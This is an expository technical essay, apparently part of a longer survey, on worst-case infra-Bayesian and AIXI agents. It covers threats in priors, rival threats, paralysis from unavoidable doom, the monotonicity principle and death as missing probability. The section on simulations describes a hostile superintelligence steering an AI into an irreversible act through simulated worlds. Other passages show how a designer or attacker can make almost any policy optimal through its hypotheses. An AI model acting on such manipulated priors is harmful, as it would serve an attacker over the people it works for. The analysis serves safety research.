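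The derivation shows that $\pi$ is optimal, but other policies may tie with it. In the twin, $\sigma$ falls short of $v$ by the reward that $\pi$ would still have collected in $\mu^{*}$ after the point where $\sigma$ deviates. If the expected future reward of $\pi$ in $\mu^{*}$ is always positive, every policy with any chance of departing from $\pi$ there has a strictly lower worst case. The optimal policy is then unique, except in what it does after histories that cannot occur when the agent follows $\pi$ in $\mu^{*}$. Leike and Hutter's theorem requires the expected reward to exceed the threshold $\varepsilon$, which determines how much prior weight the threat needs. Worst-case reasoning uses no weights, and any positive expected reward is enough.

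The threat has no effect if $v$ is 0, because every policy then has a worst case of 0 and the agent is indifferent among them. This happens if $\mathcal{E}$ is the whole class of environments that AIXI considers. That class already contains the twins for every computable policy, but Leike and Hutter note that it also contains a world with no reward whatever the agent does. The behavior of a maxmin agent over the whole class would therefore depend entirely on how it breaks ties. Leike and Hutter had to construct a special machine to produce the same indifference in a Bayesian agent with a fixed lifetime.

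Experience doesn't weaken the threat. After any history reached by following $\pi$, each environment and its twin still make the same predictions about $\pi$, so the proof applies again from that point. This holds for an agent that keeps offsets and for one that forgets branches that did not occur. The Bayesian agent abandons $\pi$ when its prospects under $\pi$ become bad enough, but a pessimist with the twins in its union never has a reason to abandon it.

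Some pessimistic agents use a hypothesis's weight to decide whether to include it in the worst case. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), the agent takes the minimum only over its most probable models, adding them in order of probability until they cover a chosen share of its belief. If that share is 95 percent and the agent considers only the true world and its twin, a threat with a weight of 0.04 is excluded, while one with a weight of 0.06 is included and counts as fully as it would in a union.

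### Threats that nobody wrote down

A designer can also put a conditional threat into the prior without meaning to. Suppose a law says that the left machine pays 0.1 a round and doesn't constrain what happens after the agent plays the right machine. The environments that satisfy this law include one where playing the right machine once ends all reward. An agent with only this law behaves just like an agent whose designer added the threat on purpose. The same happens with any law that specifies what happens under one policy and leaves the results of all other actions open.

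This is awkward for a theory whose hypotheses are supposed to be incomplete, but it doesn't affect every incomplete hypothesis. In the AXRP interview, Kosoy gives the example of an infinite sequence of bits in which every second bit is zero and the others could be anything, even the output of a process that no computer could reproduce. If the agent earns a point for each bit it guesses correctly, this hypothesis guarantees it half of the points. The unknown bits can't lower that score, because the agent's guesses don't affect the known bits or the reward for guessing them. A gap in the agent's knowledge becomes a threat only where the hypothesis allows the agent's own action to cause the harm.

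A weighted mixture offers some protection here, as it did in the example of staying or going. If the agent also has a more informative law under which the right machine pays at least 0.9, it tries that machine as long as this law has weight above 1/9. In a union, the more informative law would make no difference.

### Rival threats

A broad prior contains more than one threat, and some conflict. If a hidden superintelligence might turn the world into hell in response to any action, one might expect the threats to cancel out, leaving the agent free to follow its ordinary beliefs.

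Appel, who also writes under the name Diffractor, considered a weighted mixture of hypotheses that each demand one exact sequence of actions and bring disaster otherwise. His argument is informal. Let the $i$-th hypothesis have weight $w_i$, and suppose it gives a value near 1 to the sequence it demands and near 0 to every other. Obeying the $i$-th hypothesis then satisfies that one and violates all the rest, so its value in the mixture is

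$$V(i)\ =\ \sum_j w_j V_j(i)\ \approx\ w_i .$$

The agent follows the hypothesis with the highest weight. "Just like with AIXI, really," Appel remarks. The agent's behavior therefore depends closely on the probabilities its designer chose.

Suppose there are $n$ actions and $n$ threats, and under the $i$-th threat, action $i$ gets a reward of 1 and every other action gets 0. If four threats have weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the agent takes the first action, which is worth 0.4. Moving 0.06 from the first threat's weight to the second's makes the agent take the second action. Randomizing can't help, because a random choice is worth only the average of the weights of the actions it might pick. The threats cancel only if their weights are exactly equal.

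A prior that favors simplicity is unlikely to give every threat exactly the same weight. A threat may demand any of the more than one million ways to make 20 choices between two buttons. But if weights halve with every extra bit of description, the threat that demands "press the left button every time" far outweighs most of the others. The agent then obeys the simplest demand, and the choice of programming language can determine which demand is simplest.

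Rival threats do weaken each other in one respect, because only the difference between their weights affects the agent's choice. Suppose an ordinary hypothesis has weight 0.9, and two rival threats demanding actions A and B have weights 0.06 and 0.04. Together the threats favor A by 0.02. If B is better than A by 0.1 under the ordinary hypothesis, that adds 0.09 in B's favor, so the agent takes B. The threats change its choice only if B's advantage under the ordinary hypothesis is smaller than about 0.022. The reply that threats cancel is therefore roughly right for an agent that gives them little weight and has a good reason to prefer one action, but it fails if the options are almost equally good under the agent's ordinary hypotheses.

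In a union of the four threats, every definite action violates at least one threat and so has a worst case of 0, which leaves the agent indifferent among them. It can do better by choosing at random. If it takes action $i$ with probability $p_i$, it earns $p_i$ on average under the $i$-th threat, so its worst case is the smallest of these probabilities. The $n$ probabilities add up to one, so the smallest is at most $1/n$, which the agent achieves by making every action equally likely. With four threats, it guarantees itself 0.25. With a separate threat for each way of making 20 binary choices, it guarantees itself less than one millionth.

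Randomizing works only if Murphy must choose the environment without seeing which action is drawn. If the law lets the environment respond to the action drawn, Murphy can pick a violated threat every time, and randomizing is worth 0 as well. The hypothesis specifies which of these holds. In Aryal and colleagues' experiments with a predictor, the predictor reads the probabilities in the agent's policy but not the action drawn. They report that the same method also finds the best policy in problems such as Death in Damascus, where a traveler tries to avoid the city where Death expects him, and that some of these problems require a random choice.

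Adding an ordinary hypothesis to the union of threats may not change the agent's choice. Suppose one of the four actions pays 1 and the other three pay 0.5 under the ordinary hypothesis. Choosing uniformly earns 0.625 under that hypothesis and 0.25 under each threat, so the worst case is still 0.25 and the agent still chooses uniformly, regardless of what it knows about the ordinary world.

The result also depends on what the threats demand. Suppose each of $n$ threats forbids only a different one of $n$ actions. Choosing uniformly then guarantees $1 - 1/n$, or 0.9 with ten actions, compared with 0.1 if each threat allows only one action. A pessimistic agent therefore loses fairly little to many separate prohibitions, as long as the worst case can't depend on which action it randomly draws.

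Threats can also differ in severity. Suppose that obeying each of three threats pays 1 under that threat, while disobeying pays 0, 0.2 or 0.3:

| Action | Weight of the threat that demands it | Payoff for disobeying that threat | Value in the weighted mixture | Worst case in the union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.62 | 0 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0 |

The agent with the mixture multiplies each threat's harm by its weight and takes B. The agent with the union takes A to avoid the harshest punishment, even though the mixture gives that threat the least weight. If the agent with the union can randomize unseen, it raises its guarantee to about 0.46 by choosing A 46 percent of the time, B 32 percent and C 22 percent, so it still chooses A most often. Anyone who wanted to control this agent through its hypotheses would have a reason to make the threatened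 disaster as bad as possible, whether or not it was plausible.

### How much a designer can choose through the prior

The union derivation makes almost any policy optimal for some set of hypotheses. In an online discussion of the theory, Kosoy claimed a more general result, an unpublished theorem that an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can express virtually any guarantee a designer might want.

Her statement starts with a series of requirements, each stronger than the one before. A requirement is a function $g_n$ that sets a minimum expected utility for every environment, and a policy $\pi$ meets it if

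$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi}[U]\ \ge\ g_n(\mu)\quad\text{for every environment }\mu .$$

The designer wants the agent to meet the strongest requirement it can. According to the theorem, under mild assumptions about the functions $g_n$, there is a single infra-Bayesian hypothesis for which doing as well as possible is equivalent to meeting this goal. Kosoy adds that the series can also be continuous.

Suppose a designer picks any deterministic policy $\pi$ and sets a series of requirements, where level $c$ requires the agent to earn, in every environment, at least a fraction $c$ of what $\pi$ would earn there. The policy $\pi$ meets the requirement at $c = 1$. In a class as broad as AIXI's, no policy that ever departs from $\pi$ does, because Leike and Hutter's buddy environments pay $\pi$ more than any such policy. Requiring the highest achievable $c$ is therefore the same as requiring $\pi$. If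 Kosoy's assumptions allow this series, then for every deterministic policy, including doing nothing, a single hypothesis is enough to make it optimal.

But a designer already had this much freedom. A single environment that gives reward 1 while the agent follows $\pi$ and 0 after any deviation has the same effect, and even a Bayesian agent can include it in its prior. Kosoy's claim matters more for getting from a desired guarantee to a hypothesis. If it is true, a designer who knows what guarantee the agent should satisfy can find a hypothesis that expresses it, rather than choosing hypotheses and hoping that they lead to good behavior. The theory would not determine which guarantee is worth having. The claim also doesn't establish that the resulting hypothesis is simple, or that an agent could compute with it. Since the theorem is unpublished and she describes its assumptions only as mild,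 it is weaker evidence than the theorems about AIXI.

Kosoy gives a smaller example of this flexibility. Some decision theorists prefer to minimize the largest possible regret rather than maximize the lowest possible utility. She points out that the first rule reduces to the second if the hypotheses may depend on the utility function. One way is to give each environment $\mu$ an offset of $1 - V_\mu^{*}$, where $V_\mu^{*}$ is the best value any policy could attain there. A policy's worst case over the set then equals 1 minus its largest regret.

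Although only the offsets have changed and the environments are the same, the threat no longer deters the agent in the example with two machines. In the true world, the left machine has a regret of 0.8 and the right machine has none. In the twin, the left machine has no regret and the right machine has a regret of only 0.1, because the agent could have earned at most 0.1 a round there. If it has to commit to one machine, an agent that minimizes its largest regret therefore plays the right machine. It gives up the guaranteed 0.1 a round, and if the threat is real, it ends up in hell. In general, the threat deters this agent only if $\pi$ pays at least half as much as the best alternative would pay without the threat.

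### Why take the worst case at all

Kosoy says she uses the worst case because she wants the agent to satisfy guarantees. She is answering the objection that the mathematics doesn't seem to require the worst case and that the best case might work equally well. If the agent's hypotheses form a learnable class and the true environment satisfies one of them, then as the agent cares more and more about the distant future, its expected utility approaches at least the amount that hypothesis guarantees. Best-case reasoning provides no similar guarantee, because the best outcome a hypothesis allows may be far better than what actually happens.

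Another way to avoid the minimum would be to average over everything a law allows. In episode 14 of AXRP (2022), Kosoy objects that any average leads back to the Bayesian setting, where guarantees generally hold only for environments that match something in the prior. In the example with the bits, averaging over all possible sequences commits the agent to definite probabilities for the bits it can't predict, and these probabilities may not reflect any pattern in the actual bits. The minimum gives the agent a guarantee for the half it understands without requiring it to predict the rest.

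This is a good reason to take the worst case over what a law leaves open, but it doesn't justify pooling every hypothesis into one union. Kosoy's agents take the minimum only within each law, and she describes the approach as assuming the worst only about what is both unknown and unknowable. Ignorance that the agent can reduce by observing more belongs in the weighted part of the prior.

A conditional threat is unknowable in this sense for an agent that obeys it, and Kosoy's guarantee doesn't cover it. In the two-machine example, the true world and its twin don't form a learnable class. An agent that never plays the right machine loses 0.8 a round in the true world, however long it runs, but if it plays that machine even once, it loses everything it could still have earned in the twin.

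## Disasters that can never be ruled out

In the previous section, the agent could avoid disaster by staying with a particular policy, but many disasters can't be avoided that way. A person could have a fatal stroke in the next few seconds whatever they are doing, a meteor could come through the ceiling, or a hidden superintelligence could be waiting to ruin everything in response to some harmless act. Readers of Kosoy and Appel's work raised all three cases as objections to infra-Bayesianism, since nobody can rule these disasters out and an agent that plans for the worst seems bound to plan for nothing else. A reader of *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* worried more generally that an agent whose set contains every possible environment would behave as though it lived in the worst possible world, which would make it "do some crazy things".

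The feared result is usually called paralysis, which can mean four different things. The agent may find all its options equally good, keep to the status quo, spend its time on minor things that would still matter in a doomed world, or refuse to explore. These problems have different causes and can occur separately.

### Doom that no action can prevent

Unconditional doom is a hypothesis on which every policy has the same bad value. Suppose an agent with a weighted mixture gives such a hypothesis the weight $w_0$, and every policy is worth $c$ under it. The agent also has other laws with weights $w_i$, and $V_i(\pi)$ is the worst-case value of policy $\pi$ under law $i$. Then

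$$V(\pi) = w_0\,c + \sum_{i\ge 1} w_i V_i(\pi), \qquad V(\pi)-V(\sigma) = \sum_{i\ge 1} w_i\big(V_i(\pi)-V_i(\sigma)\big).$$

The doom hypothesis adds the same constant to every policy's value, which cancels when the agent compares two policies. The agent chooses exactly as it would if its designer had deleted the hypothesis and scaled up the other weights.

Appel used this argument to answer the objection about the meteor. Suppose an agent playing slot machines assigns 95 percent probability to the game behaving normally and 5 percent to a hypothesis under which anything could happen, including a meteor strike. In the worst case under the second hypothesis, the agent dies whichever machine it plays. If the machines pay 0.7 and 0.3 in the normal game, they are worth 0.665 and 0.285 in the mixture if death counts as 0, and the agent plays the better one. It would do the same if the second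 hypothesis had a probability of 99.9 percent. The severity of the disaster doesn't matter either, because the difference between −999,999 and −1,000,000 is the same as the difference between 1 and 0. An unavoidable event that made everything wonderful forever would cancel in the same way.

In a union, doom doesn't cancel. If $v(\pi)$ is the worst case of a policy over all the other hypotheses, adding doom changes its value to

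$$\min\big(c,\ v(\pi)\big).$$

If $c = 0$ and no payoff is negative, all the options tie, as they did for the maxmin agent over AIXI's whole class. A single hypothesis is enough to cause this paralysis, however much the agent knows about the rest of the world. With a milder doom, such as $c = 0.3$, the agent still avoids policies that guarantee less than 0.3 under the other hypotheses, but it is indifferent between a policy that guarantees 0.4 and one that guarantees 0.9.

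A designer could have the agent compare tied policies a second time without the doom hypothesis. But this works only for exact ties, and a doomed world may leave small differences between the options.

### Tearful goodbyes

One reader objected to Appel's answer on these grounds. Some actions, such as enjoying oneself or saying goodbye, keep their value even if a meteor is about to strike, so an agent that assumes the worst about the meteor would spend a lot of time saying goodbye.

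Suppose a day of work is worth 0.8 in the ordinary world and 0 if the meteor strikes, while a day of goodbyes is worth 0.3 in the ordinary world and 0.01 if the meteor strikes. Under a union, the worst case is 0 for work and 0.01 for goodbyes, so the agent says goodbye every day for as long as the meteor remains possible. Under a mixture that gives the meteor a weight of 0.05, work is worth 0.76 and goodbyes about 0.29, so the agent works.

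Appel accepted the reader's analysis for an agent that has no probability for the meteor at all. He distinguished this from an agent with ordinary probabilities over two hypotheses, one that leaves a great deal open and another on which the meteor almost certainly won't come. The second agent does something for the meteor's sake only if it costs very little in the ordinary world, like calling one's parents. If an action gains $\delta$ in the doomed world and costs $\Delta$ in the ordinary one, an agent that gives doom the weight $w$ takes it when

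$$w\,\delta > (1-w)\,\Delta .$$

With $w = 0.05$, the gain in the doomed world has to be more than 19 times the loss otherwise. A phone call that gains 0.01 in the doomed world is worth making if it loses less than about 0.0005 otherwise. If the agent were 99 percent sure of the meteor, it would accept a loss of up to 0.99 for the same gain, but at that level of confidence it would also be sensible for a person to stop working and call their parents.

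The reader also suggested a shortcut in which the agent assumes, until it learns otherwise, that the slot machines have nothing to do with the meteor, and counts only its winnings. The agent would then not have to evaluate its utility in every conceivable situation. But the reader noted that this shortcut is optimistic if the ignored part of the world can only make things worse, and pessimistic if it can only make things better, for example by offering other games to play.

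### Staying put and refusing to explore

Worst-case reasoning does not inherently favor the status quo. A stroke can kill someone who stays in bed as easily as someone who gets up, so a disaster like that is no reason to stay in bed. A pessimist keeps to the status quo only if its hypotheses make leaving look worse than staying. This happens if they include a disaster that only leaving would trigger, or if the agent knows what staying brings and its hypotheses leave everything else open. If they make staying look worse, the same pessimist will do something drastic.

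A disaster can discourage exploration even if it is unrelated to what the agent would explore. Suppose, in the earlier example of two slot machines, that the familiar machine pays 0.5 every round, while the unfamiliar one has one chance in four of paying 0.9 every round and otherwise pays 0.3 every round. Trying the unfamiliar machine once pays 0.05 less on average than playing the familiar one, but it raises the average payoff of every later round by 0.1, because the agent can then keep playing the better machine. Over 1,000 rounds, the agent earns 599.85 on average if it tries the unfamiliar machine first, and 500 if it never does.

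Suppose that a meteor may end the game after the first round. If it does, the agent earns 0.45 on average by exploring and 0.5 by staying with the familiar machine. An agent that holds "meteor" and "no meteor" as a union therefore doesn't explore, because exploring would earn it 0.05 less if the meteor struck. If a meteor could always follow the next round, and the agent recalculates its worst case before every round, it never explores. An agent that holds the two hypotheses as a weighted mixture explores unless the meteor has a weight above about 0.9995.

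The agent keeps what it earned before the meteor strikes, so this example is not unconditional doom. If the law let Murphy choose the time, the worst case would be a strike before the first round. The hypothesis would then cancel in the mixture because every policy would be worth 0 under it, so a law that allows more harm can have less effect on the agent's decision.

### Burning energy to disarm an enemy

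The hidden superintelligence is a harder case. The reader who raised it accepted that every possible action leads to hell under some hypothesis, so this risk doesn't make any action look worse than the others. But given the other laws of physics, even a superintelligence would need energy to create a hell, so using up the available energy would limit the damage, whichever action the superintelligence was waiting for. The reader concluded that a pessimistic agent might build "entropy bombs", devices that waste energy so that no enemy can use it.

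Appel answered by writing the problem as a choice under two hypotheses. In the hostile world, which has weight $\zeta_0$, the possible harm grows with the available energy. In the ordinary world, which has weight $\zeta_1 = 1-\zeta_0$, things go roughly as expected. Burning energy is worth $x_0$ in the hostile world and $x_1$ in the ordinary one, while acting normally is worth 0 and 1. In a weighted mixture, burning is worth $\zeta_0x_0+\zeta_1x_1$ and acting normally is worth $\zeta_1$. The agent therefore acts normally if

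$$\zeta_1(1-x_1)\ \ge\ \zeta_0\,x_0 .$$

The left side is the loss burning would cause in the ordinary world, and the right side is the loss it would prevent in the hostile one, each multiplied by that world's probability. With $\zeta_0 = 0.05$, $x_0 = 0.6$ and $x_1 = 0.4$, the left side is 0.57 and the right side is 0.03.

| Action | Hostile world | Ordinary world | Weighted mixture | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
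| Burn energy | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.41 | 0.4 |
| Act normally | 0 | 1 | 0.95 | 0 |

The agent acts normally under the mixture and burns energy under the union. Solving the inequality for the weight at which the two options tie gives

$$\zeta_0^{*} = \frac{1-x_1}{1-x_1+x_0},$$

which is 0.5 here. An agent with the mixture starts burning energy only if it considers the hostile world more likely than the ordinary one. If burning has the same value $x$ in both worlds, the switch comes at $1-x$, so a small suspicion is enough only when burning costs very little.

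An agent with the union can raise its guarantee from 0.4 to 0.5 by randomizing, if the harm can't depend on the result of the draw. But it still burns energy five times out of six. Appel suggests acting normally and starting to burn energy only if things begin to go badly. Suppose this plan is worth 1 in the ordinary world and $y$ in the hostile one. In the mixture, it beats acting normally whenever $y$ is above 0. Under the union, it beats every plan in the table, including the randomized one, whenever $y$ is above 0.5. The pessimist then has no reason to burn energy in advance, unless the hostile world looks just like the ordinary one until it is too late to respond.

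### Equal and opposite threats

People who argue that rival threats cancel often claim that for every hypothesis in which the agent goes to hell for doing X, there is another in which it goes to hell for not doing X.

Suppose the threat against X has weight $a$ and doing X costs $s$ if that threat is real, while the threat against not doing X has weight $b$ and a cost of $t$. In a weighted mixture, the pair shifts the comparison against X by

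$$a\,s - b\,t .$$

The threats cancel only if these two products are equal, and equal weights don't guarantee that. In the energy example, let X be an act that uses up half the available energy, and suppose the enemy can do harm in proportion to the energy that remains. Both threats have a weight of 0.05. If the agent does X, it risks a loss of 0.5 from the first threat, for an expected loss of 0.025. If it doesn't do X, it risks a loss of 1 from the second, for an expected loss of 0.05. Together, the two threats therefore give the agent a reason to burn the energy, even though it considers them equally likely. A preference for simple hypotheses can also make the weights unequal, as with the rival threats in the previous section.

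Evidence can also break the symmetry. The reader who proposed entropy bombs wondered whether the problem was just Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to cause enormous suffering if the victim refuses. Someone else might punish the victim for paying, but the stranger's threat is at least slight evidence that refusing is more likely to be punished than paying. If utilities have no limit, the stranger can name a harm so large that even this slight difference outweighs five dollars. But if utilities lie between 0 and 1, a difference of one in a billion between the weights of the two possibilities can shift the comparison between paying and refusing by at most a billionth.

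The stranger doesn't need to threaten an enormous harm to sway an agent with a union, because the agent gives full weight to any threat among its hypotheses. Adding the opposite threat to those hypotheses only makes the agent indifferent between paying and refusing, whatever else it knows about the stranger.

### Simulations and the atheist prior

The symmetry argument is weakest when someone designs the threat. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) describes an attack on a superintelligent AI, Kappa, by another superintelligence, Mu, which exists only in a hypothetical universe. To influence our universe, Mu runs simulations of Kappa's surroundings, and Kappa can't tell whether it is in the real world or in a simulation. At a moment Mu chooses, the simulation departs from what would happen in reality, in a way that makes an irreversible act in Mu's favor look best to Kappa.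 Kappa has to commit before it can see whether the departure occurs, and if it is in the real world, Mu gets what it wanted there.

The attack requires Kappa to take the simulation very seriously, which a preference for simple hypotheses can bring about. To predict its observations, an agent that treats itself as separate from its environment needs both the laws of physics and "bridge rules", which locate its sensors in the physical world and translate the physical state into what they register. These rules make the true hypothesis longer. Mu can set up its simulation so that much simpler bridge rules are enough. If this saves 20 bits and each bit halves a hypothesis's weight, the simulation starts out about a million times more probable than the real world. The attack therefore works on a Bayesian as well as on a pessimist, because a weighted mixture protects an agent only from threats with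 little weight.

Kosoy and Appel propose physicalist agents, whose hypotheses are about the physical universe and the computations it runs, without bridge rules. The simulation then loses most of its advantage in simplicity. Kosoy and Appel say that such attacks remain possible, but they expect that the malign hypotheses will no longer be overwhelmingly more likely than the true one, which should allow defenses that rely on a consensus among hypotheses.

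In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, Kosoy suggests another defense, a field called metacosmology that would study which simple laws of physics lead to intelligent life, what the resulting minds would want, and what resources they would have. The answers would indicate which simulations are likely and what their creators would be after, and therefore how far the threats are from canceling. In principle, designers could use metacosmology to give an AI an "atheist prior" that excludes simulation hypotheses, though Kosoy cautions that this might be very difficult. She also warns that the knowledge could be dangerous, and that people would need to commit in advance to refusing blackmail from potential simulators.

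It is hard to recognize which programs an atheist prior should exclude. A program that computes ordinary physics until a certain date and something else afterward could describe a simulation, but it could also describe a strange law of nature. If the prior excluded all such programs, the agent could not learn about real changes in the laws of nature. No observation before that date could show whether the designer was right to exclude them, because until then they make the same predictions as ordinary physics. The prior removes the threat only because the designer has decided in advance that it is not real.

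### What is unknown and what is unknowable

One reader objected that worst cases can be arbitrarily different from average ones, and that nobody chooses a policy by how well it would work if they were about to have a stroke. Kosoy replied that infra-Bayesianism doesn't consider the overall worst case, and that one of the laws in the prior can limit the probability of a stroke. The agent would learn this law and plan accordingly.

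Suppose a law limits the chance of a stroke today to at most one in 10,000. Even in the worst case under this law, the risk lowers the value of any plan by at most 0.0001. The prior may also contain a vaguer law that allows the chance to be as high as 1. No observation contradicts the vaguer law, but if every plan is worth nothing in its worst case, it doesn't change how the plans compare. The agent then chooses according to the more informative law, and can plan its afternoon without ruling out a stroke.

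An agent can also learn from disasters that don't happen. Suppose it gives a weight of 0.95 to a hypothesis without a meteor and divides the remaining 0.05 among hypotheses on which a meteor strikes on a particular day, with each day getting half the weight of the day before. Each day without a meteor refutes one of the meteor hypotheses, and after ten such days their total weight is about 0.00005. In a union, a meteor tomorrow is still possible after those ten days, and it counts as fully as it did on the first day.

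This approach assumes the worst only about what cannot be known, and Kosoy informally compares it to logic. A set of axioms may be true in many possible worlds, and an agent that prepares for the worst of those worlds secures every gain it can prove from the axioms.

This answers the objection about the stroke, provided that the prior contains the informative law as a separate hypothesis with some weight. If the agent's only law about strokes is the vague one, no amount of medical data will let it put a limit on the probability of a stroke. What an agent cannot know therefore depends partly on the laws its designer included. The designer can check a law about strokes against statistics, but neither the designer nor the agent can check a law about harms that leave no trace.

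### Harm in places nobody will ever observe

Matolcsi (2023), in *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle*, imagines an agent that can give a child an ice cream only if it also creates a new person and tortures him for a hundred years. The agent assumes the worst about everything it has no information on, so it assumes that the places it has never observed, such as the insides of quarks, contain an immense number of copies of every possible suffering person, including this one. Matolcsi also assumes that the badness of torturing $n$ perfect copies of a person grows more slowly than $n$, arguing that running the same simulation of a tortured person on two computers hardly seems twice as bad as running it on one.

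Suppose the badness is $\sqrt{n}$ and the ice cream is worth 0.001 on the same scale. If no copies exist yet, torturing the person costs 1, and the agent refuses. If there are already a trillion hidden copies, one more costs

$$\sqrt{10^{12}+1}-\sqrt{10^{12}}\ \approx\ 0.0000005,$$

so the agent tortures the person for the sake of the ice cream. It doesn't assume that the quarks are full of ice cream too, since that would be good news.

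Hidden torture looks like unconditional doom because it exists whatever the agent does, but it cancels out when the agent compares options only if its utility function counts each copy separately. If the badness of $n$ copies were simply $n$, a trillion hidden copies would lower the value of every option by a trillion, and one more would still lower it by 1. If the badness were $\sqrt{n}$, the hidden copies would make the agent's own act matter less. A Bayesian with the same utility function could still conclude that the torture outweighs the ice cream. Matolcsi sees no reason why a large universe should contain more copies of the torture than of the ice cream, and if both are equally common and repetition reduces their importance in the same way, the torture still outweighs the ice cream. A pessimistic agent can't rely on this argument, because taking the minimum over hypotheses breaks the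 symmetry.

Matolcsi calls the result the monotonicity principle, a name he takes from infra-Bayesian physicalism. Physicalist agents care about which computations the universe runs, and they treat an experience as a kind of computation. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, the agent derives its beliefs about computations from its beliefs about physics by a step called the bridge transform. This step can establish that a computation is running, but never that it isn't, because a closer look at the world might always reveal smaller features that depend on further computations. If $U(S)$ is the utility of a world that runs exactly the set of computations $S$, and we leave aside partly realized computations, the agent acts on

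$$\tilde U(S) = \min_{T\supseteq S} U(T).$$

The agent gives a set of computations the value of the worst set that contains it. Running more computations can never lower $\tilde U$, because fewer sets then contain them all. Kosoy illustrates this with an agent that has only two possible experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. Suppose the red room is worth 1 and the green room −1.

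| Experiences the universe runs | Utility $U$ | Value the agent acts on $\tilde U$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −1 |
| Red only | 1 | 0 |
| Green only | −1 | −1 |
| Red and green | 0 | 0 |

Adding the green room never makes the agent worse off, even though it hates being there, because it already assumes that the green room exists somewhere. Kosoy points out that the principle also makes the destruction of the universe the worst possible outcome, and means that creating a separate new world can never be bad on balance.

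People disagree about how bad this would be in practice. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* suggests that an AI with such values would usually choose well by human standards. It would go wrong if it had to choose between the end of everything and something even worse, or if it created several separate worlds and some were bad, though it would usually have no incentive to create several. According to Matolcsi, Kosoy sometimes argues that the AI wouldn't create much suffering because it could use the same resources to create happiness. Matolcsi strongly rejects this kind of reasoning. But the assumption about hidden harm doesn't extend to what the agent can see. When one commenter suggested that such an agent would do all kinds of horrible things, another replied that it soon learns that the chair in its room is intact, and so has no reason to break it.

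A reply to Matolcsi's post argues that infra-Bayesianism leads to the principle only if the agent's laws allow anything at all to be simulated somewhere. Without that assumption, the agent could treat hidden torture the same way as a stroke. In the ice cream example, the agent would refuse if a law that excludes hidden copies had a weight above roughly one in a thousand. But no statistics could support that law, so the agent's refusal would depend on its designer choosing to include it. Physicalism excludes such laws. The reply explains that allowing anything to be simulated gives hypotheses natural mathematical properties when the agent moves to a more detailed description of the world. These properties may be important for learning, but nobody knows whether they are necessary.

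Another commenter points out that random damage makes most places worse but would improve a minefield or a hell. The commenter therefore proposes setting the utility of a completely disordered world at zero and having Murphy push outcomes toward zero rather than toward the worst possible result. The agent would then plan as if the quarks contained nothing of value, rather than endless torture, and torturing a new person would still lower utility by the full amount. But the agent would lose its guarantee, since the true outcome could be worse than the one it had planned for.

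*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) removes the principle by changing the bridge transform. The new version starts from the possibilities in which as few computations run as the agent's beliefs allow, so a hypothesis can now specify that a certain program is not running. Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar change in 2021 but expected it to interfere with learning, because more precise beliefs about the world would no longer always lead to more precise beliefs about computations. The 2025 version does have this defect. Suppose there is one program with two possible results, and the agent knows nothing about the result or its connection to physics. Under the new transform, the agent concludes that the program is definitely not running. If it then learns the result, it concludes that the program is running, which its vaguer belief had ruled out. An agent that knew nothing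 would therefore deny every hidden harm under the new version, whereas it would assume all of them under the old one. The theory has no results on learning yet, so it is still unknown whether physicalist agents can learn well under either version.

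## Death as a hypothesis the agent can never confirm

An agent can't observe its own death, because it makes no observations afterward. If it suspects that an action is fatal, it can refute the suspicion by taking the action and surviving, but it can never confirm it that way. AIXI's prior contains many hypotheses in which the agent's observations end, even if its designer never thought about death. How AIXI responds to them depends on the value its designer assigns, sometimes unknowingly, to that ending.

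### Programs that stop producing observations

Some of the programs that serve as AIXI's hypotheses stop printing observations and rewards at some point, either because they halt or because they compute forever without producing the next observation. The designer can't remove these programs in advance. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) explains that no algorithm can determine which programs always produce another observation, so the mixture has to include them all.

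Suppose three programs fit everything the agent has seen, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first prints a 1 next, the second prints a 0, and the third never prints anything again. The mixture gives a probability of 0.5 to a 1 and 0.3 to a 0, which leaves 0.2 unassigned. This missing probability is the semimeasure loss. After a history $h$ and an action $a$, it is

$$L_\nu(ha) = 1 - \sum_{e} \nu(e \mid ha),$$

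where the sum runs over every observation and reward $e$ that could come next. An environment whose probabilities may add up to less than one is a semimeasure. If the loss is always zero, it is an ordinary probability distribution. Solomonoff's predictor has the same gap because, as *Solomonoff induction* (2026) sets out, it is also a mixture of semimeasures.

### Missing probability as a chance of death

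Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. The agent chooses each action after receiving an observation, so if the next observation never comes, it never acts again. They prove that the agent behaves exactly as if the missing probability were the probability of entering a state that gives zero reward forever. The value function multiplies each reward by the probability of receiving it, so an observation that never arrives adds nothing to the total, just as a reward of zero would. Death therefore has a value of zero even if the designer never chose that value.

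This matters because zero can be the worst possible reward or the best. Suppose the agent must choose once between two buttons. Button A gives a reward of 0.6 every round forever. Button B has an even chance of ending all observations immediately, and otherwise gives 0.4 every round forever. The discount weights sum to one, so a constant reward of 0.6 is worth 0.6. With rewards between 0 and 1, A is worth 0.6 and B is worth $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$, so the agent presses A.

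If we subtract 1 from every reward, rewards lie between −1 and 0. Button A is then worth −0.4. Button B gives a reward of −0.6 a round if the agent survives and counts as 0 if it doesn't, so with an even chance of death it is worth −0.3. The agent therefore presses B, even though B gives a lower reward than A in every round and may kill it. The probabilities and everything else the agent can observe are unchanged.

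If the environment were an ordinary probability distribution, with no missing probability, the shift would not affect the agent's choice. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), also by Leike and Hutter, notes that a designer can then rescale rewards without changing the optimal policies. With missing probability, subtracting $c$ from every reward lowers a policy's value by $c$ times the share of the discounted future that the agent expects to live through under that policy. That share is 1 for A and 0.5 for B, so the agent switches to B once $c$ exceeds 0.8.

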